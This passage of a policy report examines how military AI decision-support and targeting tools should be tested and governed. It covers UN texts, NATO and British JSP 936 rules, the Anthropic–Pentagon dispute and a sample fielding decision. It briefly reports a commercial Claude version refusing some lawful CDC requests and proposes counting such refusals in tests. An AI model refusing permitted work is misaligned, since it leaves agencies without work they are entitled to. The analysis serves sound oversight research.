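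The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which may mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. This conflicts with the main selling point of these systems, which is speed. A delay can lead to deaths if a launcher is about to fire, but an extra day spent checking a fixed building on a list prepared in advance may do very little harm. After use, the ICRC wants reviews of both the system's reliability and its users' behaviour, with a way to suspend the system until someone has fixed and retested it.

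### UN resolutions, summits and declarations

No treaty deals specifically with AI that advises commanders. States have agreed several political texts, none of which is legally binding.

In December 2024, a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. A second resolution, 80/58, followed in December 2025. South Korea said the second resolution had more than 60 co-sponsors, according to a UN transcript. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against the 2025 one. The resolutions urge states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, but they don't prescribe any tests.

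The second resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The talks could not adopt rules. Their formal product is a factual summary for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. *AI in the Military Domain* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) says the talks could grow into a permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to write norms together.

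Outside the UN, governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states backed the closing texts in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, but China backed only the first. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 80 states signed, and the United States and China did not (Ermert, *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War*, heise, 2026). The summit's text calls on governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail.

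The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) is more specific about testing. States that endorse it pledge to test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and to train its users to guard against automation bias. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. It has no inspections or penalties and leaves each government to decide what counts as rigorous.

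### NATO, China and the European Union

NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use for AI commit its members to lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Under the reliability principle, each application should have a well-defined use, and members should test it for that use throughout its life. These are political commitments, and members apply them through their own procedures. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard, which could eventually give different armies a common measure.

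Article 36 requires China to review new weapons. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for safer and more reliable technology and for human control of weapon systems, but doesn't explain how to test for either. China appears to have no public rules on testing military advice that are as detailed as the American or British ones.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a planning tool to a fire service and an army may therefore have to meet the Act's requirements only for the sale to the fire service.

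### Britain's JSP 936

Britain has published some of the most detailed national rules on military AI. The Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, binds the ministry's own staff. Unlike the American directive on autonomous weapons, it expressly covers decision-support tools, including those that develop courses of action. It also counts large language models as AI, whereas the Pentagon's test manual excludes generative AI.

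Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have proper assurance. Each part's executive board sends a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check, to the second permanent secretary, the ministry's second most senior civil servant. Large or risky projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent ethics check.

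Every use of AI gets a risk rating based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The organisation running the project can handle moderate and minor risks itself. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention. Staff must halt the development or use of any system that presents unacceptable risks.

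The rating depends on the risk that remains once controls are "in place and working as intended", which could create a loophole. Suppose a targeting tool's wrong nominations would pose a severe risk if nobody checked them. If the project assumes that officers will catch most of them, the rating might drop to moderate, and the decision would no longer reach the second permanent secretary. The reviewers in the earlier example caught only 30 of 100 wrong recommendations, so a project should have to measure what share of wrong nominations officers catch before it can claim the lower rating.

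The directive distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, which is recommended but not compulsory:

| What JSP 936 asks for | Force |
|---|---|
| Define the operating context and tell risk owners and operators what it is | Must |
| Test across that context, including its boundaries and realistic rare cases | Must |
| Show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside it | Must |
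| Involve users in development and testing | Must |
| Test old and new behaviour after an update | Must |
| Monitor performance in service | Must |
| Provide evidence that the testing was sufficient | Should |
| Identify other sources of information when AI gives an operator "advice" | Should |
| Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions | Should |

The last two items are the most specific to advice, and neither is compulsory. The directive requires validation, which a strict tester could take to include trials of whether a staff plans better with the tool, but it doesn't specify such a comparison. Where AI replaces human work, the directive suggests that developers may argue that the risk is no greater than before. A planning tool that failed as often as people do could meet that standard, even if its errors were harder for a reviewer to notice.

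Britain's JSP 936 accepts that nobody may be able to explain a machine-learning system's individual decisions, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand the causal link between inputs and outputs. The British position is more realistic about current models, but it makes test quality more important, especially for plans with few precedents.

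### How the British system works in practice

The directive's cover note says it is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and staff can adapt requirements they can't meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. A year after the directive was published, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reported that 17 organisations had nominated senior officers but implementation was still at a "formative stage". Every organisation's statement identified the supply of qualified people as a problem. A completed statement shows that a process exists, but the senior officers don't test or certify systems themselves, so it doesn't show that a particular tool gives good advice.

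More practical guidance arrived in 2026 with the AI Practitioner's Handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre, which Whittaker summarises in *AI and Defence*. The handbook provides templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and for system cards, which record the same for the deployed system and its surroundings. It also sets out the evidence teams should gather at each stage and the people they should raise concerns with. Its section on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

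The centre has also developed a test platform, which it hoped to open by March 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025), the platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This should help buyers discard weak models before the fuller tests that precede use. The platform does not separately assess the quality of a staff's decisions, though "performance" could include it if someone wrote suitable planning problems.

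Britain, like Washington, faces pressure to move faster. The campaign group Drone Wars reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". That wording doesn't show whether the taskforce can skip any of JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence has also replaced its AI ethics panel with an expert advisory group. The panel's chair had emphasised the value of outside challenge at its December 2025 meeting, according to the ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). The new group could provide the same challenge, depending on who its members are and what the ministry lets them see.

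Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and for openness about how Britain implements military AI. JSP 936 already formally requires much of this testing, so openness might add more than a new testing requirement would. The ministry assesses its own compliance, and the public report gives no test results for any system.

Foreign technology makes this harder. In August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train models on battlefield data. These data are more realistic than most simulations, but a model trained on the war in Ukraine would still need testing before a staff used it at sea or in a desert. Britain also depends heavily on American systems. Under JSP 936, the responsible British officer must be satisfied that a foreign system meets British policy. If an American system contains a language model, the Pentagon's manual won't have required operational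 tests of it, so the officer may have to ask for British trials.

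## What should a governance framework contain?

A governance framework sets rules for who may use a system, for which tasks and on what evidence, and who can stop it. American and British rules already include many of the necessary parts, but officials can waive some of them, and few clearly apply to AI recommendations. Every part also takes time to carry out, and the Department of Defense argues that delay is itself dangerous.

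### The dispute over speed

The department's case is understandable because a month of testing can also lead to deaths, since a launcher that nobody finds in time may kill the troops it fires at. Some faults also appear only in real use, because no trial fully reproduces an enemy who adapts. Human staff make mistakes too. According to public reporting, people kept revalidating the Minab school as a target for years, and the crew of the Vincennes overrode a correct identification by their own ship's system.

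Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed should have gone sooner, but they object that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now fields so quickly. They think that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators will either defer to it too much or learn to distrust it and work around it.

They also report that in the 18th Airborne Corps's evaluations, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The platform did save the corps a great deal of labour. These figures are two years old and cover object identification, not recommendations, and the Pentagon has no independent way to check whether the gap has closed. It is right to compare AI with fallible human staff, but somebody has to measure how well both perform.

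A model can also spread an error more widely than a single analyst can. If it has no record that a barracks has become housing, it can make the same mistake on the same day in every headquarters that uses it, and staff may take the agreement between headquarters as confirmation.

The claim that use teaches more than trials depends on how quickly use exposes a fault. Suppose a tool has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of having a hidden fault. A working tool reduces a staff's losses by 100 units a month, while a faulty one adds 300. A staff that fields the tool at once gains an average of 20 units a month until someone notices any fault, and 80 a month after that, because the staff would stop using a faulty tool. If a month of testing would reliably find the fault, a staff that tests first gains nothing in that month and an average of 80 a month afterward. Over a year,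 testing first gains an average of 880 units. Fielding at once gains 900 if use reveals a fault after one month, but 780 if it takes three.

When a missile fails to launch, the crew can report it the same day. Wrong target nominations are much harder to notice, and nine months after the Minab strike the Pentagon had still not released its findings. So the argument for learning through use is strong only if a force audits its decisions promptly.

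Supporters of speed also fear that a rival will gain a lasting lead by adopting AI first. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* questions this, comparing AI to electricity and the railway, whose value came from their many uses. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI developers have used talk of an arms race to lower safety thresholds that democratic processes should set. The fear could be justified even though it suits developers. But if the advantage goes to the force that uses AI most widely, as Kane and Chaudhry also believe, delaying one tool by a month should matter less than whether staffs can rely on it for years.

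Careful checking may also take less labor than its critics suggest. Kane and Chaudhry report Project Maven's claim that it has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. Checking each target for five minutes would take 417 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 52 people. Three separate reviews would need about 156 people, less than a tenth of the 2,000-person Iraq war cell that Maven's users matched in exercises.

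### What the published proposals ask for

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations. First, the Pentagon should extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. The extended directive would require a named person accountable for each engagement, human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, and a legal review of the software. Second, testing and security should get more money, including for simulated "military ranges" for finding misaligned behaviour, and testing should not wait for the framework that Congress has ordered. Third, they call for purchasing standards on reliability and monitoring, and fourth, for better training of operators, commanders and technical staff.

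*AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly addresses commanders who already have an AI decision-support system. It recommends limits on when and where the system is used, examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and a Responsible AI officer in each unit. Commanders could do much of this without a new law.

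The Center for American Progress urges Congress to use the fiscal 2027 defence act to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, October 2026). The Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive such a law, but Congress may take years to correct a badly drafted one. The law should therefore probably specify who must test and report, and leave the test methods to officials.

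### Risk levels and limits on use

The risk level should depend on the use, because a single rating for a model that both summarises emails and drafts strike options would be too strict for one use or too lax for the other. A basic check might be enough for summaries, while target nominations would need a full assurance case. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, where good models and data are lacking. Advice that depends on how an enemy will react should therefore need more evidence than advice on how much fuel an aircraft needs.

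Rating every use of a model creates paperwork, and uses change. For example, an officer with permission to summarise reports can ask the same chatbot to rank the targets in them. Software can log such requests and block some, but it won't recognise them all. Some dangers, such as tampering, make a model unsafe for any use. Testers should check each model version for tampering once, then test each risky use separately.

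Approval should cover only the operating envelope that the evidence supports. CSET wants commanders to set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system. This would prevent a staff fighting in a forest from relying on trials held in a desert, but it could also leave the staff without the tool when the fighting moves somewhere unexpected. An enemy who learned the limits could choose to fight outside them. A commander could be allowed to exceed the envelope for 72 hours in an emergency, provided that the commander records the reason and testers review the results. If a headquarters uses this exception every week, either the envelope is too narrow or the headquarters is ignoring it.

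### Independent testers and the person who signs

Programme offices and suppliers want their systems in service, so they have reason to choose tests that the systems will pass. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on suppliers' own benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends tests that are led by the Pentagon, continue after purchase, and measure how well people and AI work together.

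Independent testers are scarce and know less about a system than its builders do, and getting a security clearance takes most of a year. Developers should therefore keep running their own tests, while an independent office holds the hidden test cases and reports separately. Kane and Chaudhry propose that Congress fund test centres at universities and federally funded laboratories, some of which already do classified work.

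Kane and Chaudhry also suggest a way to save time. Before software goes onto a government network, officials must certify that it won't endanger the network, which can take 12 to 18 months. Their proposal would make this approval provisional for fast-changing models, monitor them continuously, and keep a separate, compulsory check on whether the system does its job. This is a sensible trade because saving a year on certification would leave many months for trials. But tests for intruders and corrupted data would become more important, since a less secure system would already be on the network.

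Once the testers have reported, one named person should decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and sign if they do. Otherwise, after a wrong strike, the supplier can blame the data, the data office can blame the reviewer, and the reviewer can blame the tool. But a colonel ordered to field the tool within 30 days could become a scapegoat for a fault that only an engineer could have found. The person who signs therefore needs enough rank to refuse and the testers' full report, including any dissent. A superior who overrules a refusal should have to sign instead. Officials may also delay to protect themselves, and a deadline for accepting or refusing the risk would limit this.

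### Expiry, stages and suspension

A governance framework should set an expiry date for test evidence, because models, data and enemies change. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI programme through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing guidance on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance declines. Other documents fill some of the gaps, but each programme office has to find and interpret them.

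Retesting takes a lot of expert time. If experts need 500 hours to judge a set of recommendations, four rounds a year would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time expert for each tool. Approval might also lapse in the middle of a battle, when taking away a familiar tool could be more dangerous than keeping it. The person who signed the approval could extend it once, for perhaps 30 days, if recent audits showed no decline in the tool's performance.

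A tool's authority can also widen in stages. It might begin in shadow mode, making recommendations that the staff don't see. The staff could next use it to direct drones, and later to nominate targets. Shadow mode eases the trade-off between testing and learning from real use, because testers see the tool's advice on real cases before anyone acts on it. But testers can't learn from shadow mode how officers will react to that advice, and success at directing drones is weak evidence about strikes. Each stage should therefore have its own test, and commanders shouldn't assume that a tool will advance to the next one.

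The conditions for suspending a tool are best written before it is used, when no campaign depends on it yet. They are useless if staff can't work without the tool. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target for removing Claude because the model was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that staff who keep deferring to AI may lose the skill to make complex assessments, so a headquarters needs to practise working without the tool, even though this takes time away from current work.

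An enemy could also try to trigger a suspension, for example by planting decoys until the tool's error rate rises. Returning the tool to a narrower use would often be better than switching it off. If decoys fool it, for instance, staff could still use it to decide where to look.

### Incident reports and outside oversight

Without a shared reporting system, one headquarters may repeat a mistake that another discovered months earlier. CSET wants Responsible AI officers to document system flaws and user errors, much as the armed services already report mishaps. Reports take time, and officers may hide mistakes if reporting them damages their careers. Protecting people who report in good faith would help, but that protection must not cover anyone who knowingly ignored a warning. The officer who collects the reports should also not answer to the programme that built the tool.

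Secret systems are hard for outsiders to check, but publishing a tool's exact weaknesses, such as its miss rate for netted launchers, would help an enemy exploit them. That risk is a good reason to keep such details secret, but not to hide how many targeting tools are in use, how many have current test evidence, or how often officials have waived a test. Legislators and auditors with security clearances could see the detailed results, and the public could see the totals.

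Outside oversight depends on people with the skill and time to understand the results. Kane and Chaudhry want part of the testing done outside the Pentagon, with reports to Congress. They say that Congress had authorised three bodies to test and oversee AI, but by August the deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

### What a supplier may limit

A supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, but armed forces don't want a company to decide what they may do with it. This conflict led to the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions,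 but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk or might use emergency powers to compel it.

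The department's case, which Thayer (2026) puts well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a tool that a mission depends on, commanders can't be sure the tool will be available when they need it. In this case, Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. According to the court, the company couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

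A supplier could still train a later version to refuse certain tasks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder form of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Nothing in the court record suggests malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Testers can look for such refusals by giving each new version a set of lawful tasks the staff will need and counting how many it refuses or does badly.

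The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though it said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to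 rehear it.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude gave good military advice. Anthropic's two bans also wouldn't have stopped military staff from using Claude to rank targets for people to approve, so that use would still have needed testing.

Kane and Chaudhry see problems in leaving such policy to companies. But they argue that the department's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge of proper use. They also argue that the June memorandum made matters worse by ordering agencies to end contracts with suppliers that impose limits. A supplier that knows of a weakness in its product now has a commercial reason not to restrict the product's use.

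A good framework would require suppliers to state which uses they have tested and where they expect the model to fail. The defense department could go beyond those uses, but only after its own testers had tried the new use and a named official had accepted the risk. This would leave the decision with elected governments and give the person making it the supplier's knowledge of the model. Suppliers might exaggerate the model's weaknesses to avoid blame or influence policy, which is another reason for the department to run its own tests.

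Those tests require much more access than an ordinary customer has. Testers need:

- a frozen copy of the exact model version, on a network where they can use classified data
- the instructions, tools and databases that surround the model in service
- permission to run thousands of trials and keep the full logs
- an account of the training data and of any built-in refusals
- access to the model's internals when they are looking for tampering
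- notice of every change before it reaches users

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that contracts include similar duties to share design information, partly so that users and testers don't overlook "hidden AI" inside a larger system. Suppliers will worry that their models or trade secrets could leak. Testing at a secure site would reduce that risk but add to the cost.

Changing suppliers doesn't remove the need for this access, because the models that replaced Claude in Maven need the same tests. At a hearing in May, one of the appeals judges called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government has since conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model.

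### A sample fielding decision

A fielding decision should be short enough for a busy officer to read. In this example for the fictional nomination tool, the programme asked for permission to nominate all vehicles and buildings, and the authority approved only part of the request. The staff considers a wrong strike 20 times as bad as a missed target, so at least 95 percent of nominations have to be right.

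| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the tool, with radio intercepts as the second source |
| Approved use | Direct drones to possible military vehicles. Nominate a truck only after intercepts have confirmed it and a drone has watched it for an hour. |
| Envelope | One theatre, on open ground without snow. Trained reviewers handle at most 12 nominations an hour each. |
| Not approved | Nominating buildings, striking on the tool's score alone, or declaring an area free of rocket launchers |
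| Evidence in favour | The tool found 78 of 80 trucks. In the final trial, 297 of 300 nominations that passed every check were military, which supports an error rate below 3 percent. In a randomised exercise, staff found more targets with the tool and made no more wrong strikes. |
| Known faults | The tool missed 8 of 20 launchers and flagged a quarter of farm vehicles. It and the second source both flagged 50 former barracks that are now housing. Reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors when they had five minutes for each nomination, but only 6 of 20 when they had 14 seconds. |
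| Remaining risk | Up to 3 in every 100 approved nominations may be wrong. The theatre's deputy commander accepts this risk by name, after reading the independent testers' full report. |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or immediately if the model, the second source or the database format changes |
| Checks in service | Each month, independent auditors examine 200 approved nominations and 100 rejected ones. Staff report every near miss. Cleared legislators receive the results. |
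| Stop nominations if | An audit finds 14 or more errors among the 200 approved nominations; a strike that passed every check hits a school, clinic or home; reviewers no longer have five minutes for each nomination; or flags fall by half in a week for no known reason. If an audit finds 11 to 13 errors, auditors draw a second sample at once. |
| Who can stop it | Any reviewer can hold a nomination, and the watch officer can suspend all of them. Only the deputy commander can restart nominations, after a retest. |
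| Fallback | The tool may still direct drones unless the watch officer suspends that too. Staff nominate targets by hand, which they practise every week. |
| Next stage | The authority will consider buildings once the tool displays the age of each record and warns users about at least 48 of 50 planted out-of-date entries. |
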